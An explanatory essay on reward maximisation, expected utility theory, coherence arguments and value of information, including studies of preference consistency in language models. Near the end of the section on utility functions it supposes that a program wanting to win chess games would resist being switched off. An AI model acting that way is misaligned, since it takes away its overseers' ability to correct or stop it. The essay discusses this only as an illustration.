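In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky had already asked what someone who believes in another's intelligence should expect to see. He imagined Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". A novice trying to guess the next move can only look for a good one, so the guess would be the same for either player. But the novice can still give a high probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won, and that prediction would prove wrong if Kasparov kept losing.

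The prediction that Kasparov will win depends on what he wants and how well he plays. If someone has paid him to lose, his skill doesn't make a win more likely. The friend who drives us to the airport must also know the city well enough to get there, which Yudkowsky described as a fact about the friend and the city together. We don't need to know where the drive begins, because from a different house the friend would make different turns and still reach the airport.

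Predicting that Kasparov will win because he is strong is not circular, even if we call him strong only because he has won before. Chess ratings summarise a player's past results against many opponents, and they predict results against new ones. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, even if the two have never met. Someone could work this out from the ratings without understanding chess.

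In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether a coin would count as an intelligent optimiser. Nobody can predict a single toss, but a thousand tosses of a fair coin will produce between 450 and 550 heads more than 99% of the time. The reader guessed that an intelligent optimiser differs from a coin in the complexity of its algorithm.

A simpler difference is that we can work out the likely total from the chance of heads on each toss, but the novice can't predict that Kasparov will win from guesses about single moves, because those guesses are the same for Kasparov and Mr. G. The driver will also find another route to the airport if the police close a road, whereas nothing brings the total back to 500 if someone bends the coin.

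### Reward as an explanation of abilities

*Reward is enough*, a DeepMind paper by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), is the most ambitious attempt to explain abilities by a goal. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Its framework is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to make the total reward as large as possible.

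In the main example in "Reward Is Enough", a squirrel's reward is being full. To stay full in a real forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. It doesn't need separate goals for good memory or good eyesight, because both help it avoid hunger.

"Reward Is Enough" proposes that an agent pursuing a simple reward in a rich enough world would need many abilities that nobody had specifically rewarded. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. This is a stronger claim than saying that one could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour.

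"Reward is Enough" takes its best evidence from the board game Go. Researchers had long studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had trouble combining the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. It learned to handle every phase of the game and found new opening sequences.

Silver and his co-authors argued that reward explains why an ability exists. A theory of object recognition may describe how well an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but reward explains why the distinction matters, because animals that confuse them get eaten. This is an explanation of the same kind as Marr's account of why a cash register adds instead of multiplying.

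The hypothesis in *Reward is Enough* (2021) leaves the mechanism open. The paper calls it "agnostic to the nature of the agent" and allows that a good agent might use algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. The paper separately conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire the abilities associated with intelligence in practice, but it does not guarantee how quickly. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) accepts the framework as interesting, then asks which learning algorithm to use and what the reward should be, looking to animals for answers.

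### Objections to the reward hypothesis

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called Silver and his co-authors' argument circular. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compared this to the student in Molière's play who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive" property.

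This is fair to the hypothesis in its most general form. If intelligence is achieving goals, and maximising reward is achieving goals, no observation could show that reward maximisers lack intelligence. But its narrower claims could be false. For example, if a squirrel could stay full by eating whatever it found, without hiding any food, hunger would not explain its memory for hiding places.

Roitblat's other objection is that reward can select among the things an agent already does but can't create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. In evolution, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply the variations. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a way of searching through possible moves, and a format that maps each position to a list of move probabilities, so the program never had to learn that it was playing a game or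 that players take turns.

Silver and his co-authors did not think that agents must start from nothing, noting that a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. A reader of Roitblat's article similarly suggested that survival and reproduction may also have shaped the inherited structures. This may explain why those structures exist, but it doesn't describe any of them.

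Other critics accepted that goals explain abilities but doubted that a single number can represent the goals. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agreed that a single-number reward could account for knowledge, learning and imitation, but disagreed that it could account for social intelligence, the full complexity of human language or adapting to new tasks. An agent can adjust almost at once when safety starts to matter more if it has tracked food and safety separately, but not if it has seen only a combined score.

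They also pointed out that adding up weighted goals can exclude reasonable compromises. Suppose a squirrel can feed in three places. One scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for food and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to one, at least one of the extreme places always gets a total of 5 or more, while the balanced place gets 4. A squirrel that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never feed in the balanced place, even though it may be the only one where the squirrel neither starves nor gets eaten. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would pick the balanced place, so the example is an objection to weighted sums rather than to all single-number scores.

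Animals seem to have many rewards. Vamplew and colleagues describe how, even for salt, the body uses separate signals from the tongue, the digestive system and the blood. Evolution may select only for reproduction, but it produced animals that seek food, water and company, and they need not have reproduction as a goal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Suppose a robot may patrol a circular corridor in either direction but must never turn back. If circling clockwise and circling counterclockwise both earn the maximum reward, then a step either way is equally good at every point, so pacing back and forth also earns the maximum. Including the robot's last step in its situation would solve this.

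Such results bear most directly on an older claim by Richard Sutton, one of the four DeepMind authors, that all goals can be expressed as maximising total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) worked out the exact conditions under which this claim holds, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) noted that these conditions exclude goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Course slides from McGill University treat *Reward is enough* more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as a single formulation of the whole problem.

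*Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) tested a reward much like the squirrel's. Its agents earned reward for satiation, up to a fixed limit, and learned by a standard reinforcement learning method. In both tasks, they ended up relieving their needs without solving the task, although solving it would have earned more reward. This doesn't refute the hypothesis about what a perfect reward maximiser would do, but it counts against assuming that a learning agent will become one.

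Like the column adder and the tape machine, Deep Blue and AlphaZero did the same task, winning at chess, in different ways. Deep Blue judged positions by rules its programmers had written and tuned, while AlphaZero used a neural network trained on games it played against itself.

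## Expected utility as an account of how minds choose

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, as they are in most choices. A squirrel hiding a nut, for example, can't know where other squirrels will look. Yudkowsky relies on the theory when he predicts how advanced AI will behave.

### The formula

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) introduces expected utility theory with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. The bet's expected monetary value is 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it.

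Now suppose that the person has exactly £4 and needs it for the bus home. Losing it would matter far more than winning £10. The theory therefore replaces sums of money with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome. It also uses the agent's own degrees of belief, since the true chances are often unknown:

expected utility of an act = sum, over all possible states of the world, of (probability of the state × utility of what the act leads to in that state)

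Let ending up with nothing have a utility of 0, keeping the £4 a utility of 8, and ending up with £14 a utility of 10. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and declining it is worth 8, so the passenger should decline. If the coin landed heads nine times in ten, the bet would be worth 9 and the passenger should accept. (The same arithmetic can put a price on inspecting the coin first, which is the value of information.)

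### What the axioms prove

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed where such numbers could come from. They started with an agent's preferences between options, where an option may be a gamble with known probabilities, and assumed four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
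- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who prefers £2 to £1, and £1 to death, must accept a small enough risk of death for the extra pound.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, if the two gambles are otherwise identical.

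Their theorem is that any agent satisfying all four has a utility function and always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. To construct the function, we give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 10. For any outcome in between, we find the gamble between the best and worst that the agent likes just as much. The passenger likes keeping £4 as much as an 80% chance of £14, so keeping it gets a utility of 8. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching simple gamble. Each option is then equivalent to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the higher chance.

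The utilities therefore summarise the passenger's preferences. We gave the £4 a utility of 8 because of the gambles the passenger would accept, and the proof doesn't require the passenger to have that number in mind.

People often violate the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais gave an example in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less.

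### Money pumps

A coherence argument gives agents a reason to satisfy the axioms by showing that those who don't can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay 1 coin to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 10 coins. A trader swaps the agent's apple for a banana, leaving it with 9 coins, then the banana for a carrot, leaving 8, and then the carrot for the original apple, leaving 7. The agent's preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after three rounds in total the agent has the same apple and 1 coin.

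Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky used arguments of this kind to conclude that a very capable AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility. They reasoned that developers and competition will tend to remove weaknesses from AI systems, including vulnerability to money pumps. Bales examined a simple version of this argument and rejected each step.

One gap is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Someone who refuses any risk of death, however small, will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk and also a penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. This may be odd, but each penny buys some safety, so there is no guaranteed loss. Philosophers have offered money pumps for the other three axioms, although Elliott Thornley disputes that the one for completeness works for AI.

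Capable agents may also tolerate some circular preferences. In an example from Bales, a company board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the board's majority votes form a circle. Many boards still vote this way, even though companies face fierce competition. A money pump works only if someone knows the circular preferences and has the right goods to trade, and a swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying. The effort needed to remove every circular preference might do more good elsewhere, for example in learning how financial markets work.

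Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation will push AI some way toward maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often. This seems reasonable, because a system that regularly trades fruit with people who know its preferences would soon lose money if those preferences were circular, but it could keep odd preferences about things nobody offers it.

### Describing a choice and making it

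Even perfectly consistent choices would not show how an agent makes them. Bales distinguishes between an agent that holds probabilities and utilities, multiplies them and picks the option with the highest total, and one that merely acts as if it did. The theorem supports only the second description.

Like the column adder and the tape machine, two betting machines could give the same answers by different methods. One does the multiplication, and the other looks up each bet in a table of correct answers. No trader can make a guaranteed profit from either. But if the prize rises from £10 to £12, the first machine can recalculate, while the second can't answer unless its table has an entry for the new bet.

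The full calculation is also too large for any real mind to carry out. A hundred yes-or-no facts about the world give more than 10³⁰ possible states. Some researchers have argued that an agent therefore could not even act as if it maximised expected utility, because always choosing correctly would mean it had somehow solved the intractable problem. Bales notes that an agent could still come close by describing the world coarsely or by taking shortcuts. Expected utility theory does not specify which shortcuts a brain or a computer takes, though they would be a large part of how it chooses.

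### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks that expected utility describes something deep about minds. In September 2021, he and Ngo discussed for about 45 minutes whether there is good evidence for this.

Yudkowsky had suggested earlier that day that people could learn the concept by taking an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility and working out how to pump money from it, a few dozen times. In his view, anything that gives different weights to possible paths through time is using utility, even if it doesn't think in numbers. Even a sense of honour can help someone steer toward a destination without their seeing it that way.

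Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, since humans had gone to the moon even though evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna. Ngo replied that he was asking about successful predictions that someone had made using the theory.

Yudkowsky said that novel predictions are rare because people have usually already made the same predictions for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that humans will enjoy orgasms, but a sceptic will dismiss this as common sense. Ngo agreed that most of a deep theory's predictions aren't new, but pointed out that the theory of evolution had still led people to a range of novel ones. He expected the same of expected utility if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed.

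Yudkowsky then predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible paths through time. He expected that, by default, it will roughly multiply the two sets of weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Ngo again asked for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky offered everyday ones, such as that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it.

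Ngo worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and said that science guards against this by testing advance predictions. Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and must reason from them even though we have already seen the results. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it a bigger omission that expected utility theory had not successfully predicted anything about either.

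Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo took "deep fundamental theory" to mean something more complicated than he intended, and asked whether addition or probability counted as one. Ngo said that both did and that both had led to novel predictions. For probability, he gave the example of the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then cite every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as rules for when to stop searching, though he thought this would be too easy. Ngo considered these examples better than nothing, but thought they related to shallower properties of the theory.

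Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the discussion in the comments after publication. Ngo said that being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, in which money also "flows". He admitted that he was exaggerating, but he thought the theory was well defined only in limited artificial settings and might be only a metaphor elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of idea. He said that nobody should test calculus by whether it predicts a planet, and that the proper question is how we know that a real thing comes close to the abstraction.

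That is the right question, but it supports Ngo's request for evidence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't in dispute, but only observation can show whether people or AI systems come close to maximizing expected utility. The moon landings show that humans can pursue distant goals in unfamiliar conditions, but a mind that ranked its plans roughly, without multiplying probabilities by utilities, might do so too. That multiplication is the distinctive part of the theory, and people's choices in Allais's gambles don't fit it.

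Yudkowsky's prediction about trained networks is more informative than his examples from daily life because researchers could check it by looking inside the networks.

### A test on bacteria

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, responded in the comments with a prediction that biologists could check. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its membrane and other resources, and it can often make the same resource in several ways. It may be able to turn substance A into B and also B back into A, because its surroundings sometimes contain too much A and sometimes too much B. If each conversion uses energy, running both at once wastes it. Wentworth predicted that the cell will suppress one conversion, depending on which substance is more plentiful.

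He extended this to any number of substances and reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, each substance can be assigned a value so that the cell suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces. This rules out the chemical version of a money pump, in which a cell turns A into B, B into C and C back into A, using one unit of energy at each step. For every step to be worthwhile, B must be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C, which is impossible. A cell that ran all three reactions at the same time would therefore contradict the prediction.

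Wentworth pointed out that this tests only utility, since it involves no uncertainty. Testing expected utility would mean looking at stores such as fat, whose value should be a consistently weighted average of their values in the environments the organism might face next. He offered both as advance predictions because he had not seen experimental results on either. Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it.

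Another commenter doubted that the test could refute the theory, because Wentworth had written that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably find that the cell was using its resources for something they hadn't yet understood. Wentworth answered that this was itself a prediction, and that if biologists investigated a wasteful cycle and found nothing new, it would count heavily against expected utility. A third reader compared the case to a heat engine that seems to exceed the thermodynamic limit on efficiency, where a physicist would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics.

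Biochemists know of such loops and call them futile cycles. Some fat cells in mammals run them to produce heat, which is useful to a cold animal. Wentworth's fallback works well there because we can check whether the cycles speed up in the cold. It would work badly if biologists could keep proposing new purposes forever, so the test needs a limit, set in advance, on which purposes count and how long to search for them. Wentworth had already allowed that cells may burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a signal, so he expected many exceptions in signalling networks.

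Even if the prediction succeeded, we would learn little about the mechanism. Natural selection favours bacteria that waste less, so they don't need to calculate values. The mechanism lies in the enzymes. In many cells, for example, a molecule that speeds up one enzyme also slows down the enzyme for the reverse reaction.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Bales shows that we can make seemingly inconsistent choices consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail. The agent that paid 3 coins to go from apple to banana to carrot and back seemed to have circular preferences, but perhaps it wanted a banana first, then a carrot and then an apple, and was willing to pay for the variety.

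We can find a utility function that fits any behaviour. We list everything the agent did, give each of those actions a positive utility, and give everything else 0. The agent's actions then have the highest expected utility. By this method, even a rock maximises expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in 2018 and Ngo in 2019 raised objections of this kind to using coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. Hanson had already made much the same point about optimisation.

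Defenders reply by restricting which utility functions count. One restriction allows only goals about the future state of the world, which excludes valuing an action for its own sake. Enjoyment of swapping then can't justify the fruit trader's swaps, and if the trader cares only about which fruit and how many coins it ends up with, it has lost 3 coins for nothing. Wentworth's test similarly assigned values only to substances, so running a reaction couldn't count as a benefit to a cell in itself.

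This restriction excludes a good deal of human behaviour. Many people won't lie even when a lie would help them and nobody would find out. Such people may still act as consistent planners whenever no rule of this kind applies, but then the prediction depends on knowing which rules a person has.

Bales suggests other ways to find suitable limits. We might study current AI systems and expect their successors to have similar goals, or assume that successful agents have fairly simple utility functions. We would also have to restrict the agent's probabilities, because someone with strange enough beliefs could do almost anything in pursuit of an ordinary goal. All of this requires knowledge about the agent that the axioms don't supply, and once we have it, the axioms may add little to our prediction. If we know that a program wants to win as many chess games as possible, we can guess, without calculating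 an expected utility, that it will resist being switched off.

### How consistent are language models?

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed. They then checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. If a model answered at random, a quarter of these sets would be circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were.

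*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar scores for transitivity, from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's most advanced models in the sample. The models did worst at ignoring irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two. (Economists call this independence too, but it is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom.)

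A model can have no circular preferences and still not behave as if it had a single set of utilities. Suppose it chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. These preferences are not circular, because it still chooses A over C more often than not. But if its choices came from fixed utilities plus random noise, it should choose A over C at least 90% of the time, because the utility gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C.

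In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied this stricter test to seven models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the larger city, the longer-lived isotope and the person a runaway car should hit. Every combination of model and task failed the test, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. One model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

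Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may combine several consistent rankings, as the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol do. They estimate that describing the choices about the runaway car takes from 1 ranking for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The method becomes less reliable at five, so the higher figure is uncertain.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas and reached a different conclusion. No model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets, but most choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and there was little sign that models switched between several rankings. The two studies used different questions and statistical tests, so both results may hold. Both studies measure choices, and Chawla and colleagues state that they mean only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

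Transitivity alone doesn't show that a model weighs outcomes by their probability. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues also offered models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. This also held when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates.

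*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a direct test of the independence axiom. A model chooses between two gambles, and then between the same gambles after the researchers mix a third into both. But for this test, they told the model to act as an agent that maximises money, so a good score would show that it can follow that instruction consistently, not that it has consistent preferences of its own.

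Another result from Mazeika and colleagues raises doubts about consistency over time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. An agent with such a curve can reverse its preference as the payments get closer. Suppose it divides any sum by 1 plus a tenth of the number of months it must wait. It then values $1,300 in six months at about $813, so it prefers $1,000 now. But it values $1,000 in 24 months at $294 and $1,300 in 30 months at $325, so it prefers the later payment. If it were due the $1,000 in 24 months, a trader could charge it $1 today to switch to the $1,300, and another $1 in two years to switch back, when the $1,000 would be available immediately. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o would accept both trades, since the experiment did not follow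 its choices over time.

### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They asked whether a model that fails repeatedly makes the same mistake each time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or makes different mistakes. They ran each question at least 30 times for most tasks, then divided the total error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the scattered part. They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are all scatter.

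The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy.

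Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The LessWrong writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper's score does not measure what people usually mean by incoherence. Because the score is a ratio, a nearly perfect model counts as almost completely incoherent if its few tiny errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that the word "coherence" caused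 confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for advanced AI.

The result on length is stronger, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. Models produce longer reasoning on difficult questions, which might explain the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, with about the same accuracy. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The cause would then lie in the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

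These experiments don't contradict *Utility Engineering*, because Hägele and colleagues compared a model's answers with a target they had chosen, while Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's choices with one another. A model could have perfectly transitive preferences and still make scattered mistakes in physics. Hägele and colleagues measured outputs and write that they did not investigate the mechanisms behind the trends.

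In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the utility of each outcome from a model's internal state while it processed the outcome's description. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the numbers inside a network. In larger models, these estimates predicted the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

This is evidence that the networks contain information about which outcomes they will favour. But a probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the result doesn't show that this information produces the choice. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the numbers the probe reads and checking whether the model's choices change as predicted. To confirm Yudkowsky's prediction, they would also have to find where the network represents probabilities and show that it combines them with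 the utilities by something like multiplication.

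## Value of information as an account of inquiry and thought

Expected utility can rank an agent's options, and it can also measure how much the agent should expect to gain from finding something out before choosing. The decision analyst Ronald Howard described this gain, the value of information, in 1966.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone can choose between a certain utility of 50 and a gamble with a 40% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 0. The gamble's expected utility is 40, so a person who must choose without knowing how it will turn out takes the 50.

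Now suppose the person can learn the gamble's result before choosing. Four times in ten the news is good and they take the 100. Otherwise they take the 50. On average they get 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, which is 20 more than before, so they should pay anything up to 20 for the answer. In general:

value of information = expected utility of choosing after learning the answer − expected utility of choosing now

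An answer is worth something only if it could change the choice. If the certain amount were 100 instead of 50, the person would take it whatever the gamble's result, and the answer would be worthless.

Weaker evidence can be valued the same way. A test that predicts the gamble's result correctly 80% of the time is worth 10. When it predicts a win, the chance of winning rises from 40% to about 73%, so the person gambles. A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even when it predicts a win, the chance of winning rises only to 50%, which makes the gamble no better than the certain 50.

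The person does learn something about the gamble from the weaker test, so learning more does not always mean choosing better. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that the two coincide when the task is to state a probability and the score is its logarithm, but not for decisions in general.

### When free information does harm

Free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. The agent can always make the choice it would have made without the answer, so choosing in light of the answer is at least as good on average. A particular answer can still leave the agent worse off. If the 80% test wrongly predicts a win, the person gambles, gets nothing and would have done better not to ask.

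Information can leave real people worse off even on average, because they may misjudge how reliable it is. Suppose the test is right only 55% of the time but the person trusts it as if it were right 90% of the time. They will gamble whenever it predicts a win, although their chance of winning is then only about 45%. They will average 47.5, less than the 50 they could have had by ignoring the test.

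Information can also change what other people are willing to do. If homeowners and insurers all learned in January which houses would burn down that year, nobody could buy fire insurance, and every homeowner would have faced a greater risk than if nobody had learned this. Using information also takes effort, and more of it does not always improve the result. Thorstad (2022) notes in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* that simple decision rules reliably do better than more complex ones in some settings. One reason is that a complex rule can fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

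### Deciding whether to think

Thinking can be valuable in the same way, even though it adds no new observations. A chess player can see the whole board without knowing which move is best. In 1968 I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search by how much further search was expected to improve the choice of move. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) credit Matheson with the same general idea in the same year, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with developing it into a full theory between 1988 and 1991.

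In Russell and Wefald's theory, a step of thought is worth taking if the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the resources the step uses. This expected net benefit is called the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it to also include the further steps that the first one makes possible and the resources they use.

Suppose a chess player gives a safe knight move a 60% chance of winning and a queen sacrifice 55%. The 55% is an average over two cases. The player thinks there is a 20% chance that the sacrifice is sound. If it is, it would win 95% of the time, and if not, 45%. If the player works out whether the sacrifice is sound before moving, they can play it when it is sound and the knight move when it isn't, which raises their overall chance of winning to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

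Thinking therefore adds 7 percentage points. If the minutes it takes would lose the player 2 points later in the game, they should think. With ten seconds left on the clock, they should move the knight without thinking further.

Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of thinking steps an ideal thinker takes can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the first example, perfect information is worth 20, so if each step costs 1, the ideal thinker takes at most 20 steps on average.

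In a single case, however, an ideal thinker may spend more effort on a decision than the decision is worth. The evidence for and against an option can keep cancelling out, leaving the thinker as uncertain as at the start. The next step is then as worthwhile as the first was, because the thinker cannot recover the effort already spent.

### The regress

Estimating the value of a thought also takes thought. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) pointed out that resources spent on the estimate are no longer available for solving the problem.

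Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with someone saving for retirement. The saver has to decide how much to put aside, but could first choose a method for deciding, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. They could also think about how to choose between those methods, and so on without end. Each level takes much more work than the one below it, and the benefits soon shrink.

Even at a single level, the exact calculation is usually impossible. The value of a test depends on which other tests might follow it, and ten tests have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) describes how practitioners avoid this problem by assuming that they will do only one more test.

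This one-step approximation tends to stop too early. One 60% test of the gamble is worth nothing, as we saw, but two independent ones are worth 2.4 together. Both will predict a win 24% of the time, and the chance of winning is then 60%, which makes the gamble worth 10 more than the certain 50. Someone who looks only one test ahead would pay nothing for the first. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the approximation recommends another step, the ideal strategy does too, so the approximation never stops too late.

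The approximation can still work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the one-step assumption untenable in general but used it in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions by the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

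Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, similarly found that rough estimates of the value of information saved much computation and reduced reward only slightly.

These shortcuts stop the regress because the programmers have already decided that the program will use a formula that takes little computation, so the program doesn't consider whether to use it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people acquire similar shortcuts through evolution, childhood development and learning. On their account, we mostly follow simple rules that already strike a good balance between the quality of our decisions and the effort of making them, so we don't have to calculate that balance ourselves.

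Such rules sometimes give poor results. In another of Thorstad's examples, a traveller books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has three stars and breakfast. The rule saves a lot of searching, but the traveller will reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and may end up in a mediocre one for $149.

### Experiments on human planning

Psychologists have tested whether people plan as if they were weighing the value of each thought against the effort it takes. In experiments published in 2022, participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at each stop. The points were hidden, but participants could click on a stop to reveal them before setting off. Each click meant a three-second wait, which stood in for the effort of thinking. The researchers worked out the best possible clicking strategy and compared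 it with participants' clicks.

In the first experiment, the 95 participants averaged 0.92 points less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and almost 5 points more than random clicking. They usually looked further along whichever route seemed best so far.

Participants also adapted to changes in the web. In a later experiment they could click anywhere, and in one version the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes. Participants tended to look there first and plan backward, as the best strategy does. But they also tended to check stops in the order the spider would reach them, even when another order was equally good. When the stakes were equally large at every stop, about 92% of clicks followed that order, compared with 76% for the best strategy.

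The experiments did not show how people came so close to the best strategy. The one-step approximation, though a natural guess, generally earned less than the best strategy and predicted people's clicks poorly. The webs were also small and fully visible, and clicking may not be much like planning in one's head.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied a more natural task. They analysed more than 12 million online games using the chess program Stockfish. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish chose after looking one move ahead with the move it chose after a much deeper search. They measured how much thinking would help by the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves.

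Players thought longer when thinking would help more. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when deeper search would raise the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would make no difference. This relationship was modestly stronger in better players. Players also spent longer on positions that looked uncertain but where the obvious move was best, which makes sense because they couldn't know that in advance.

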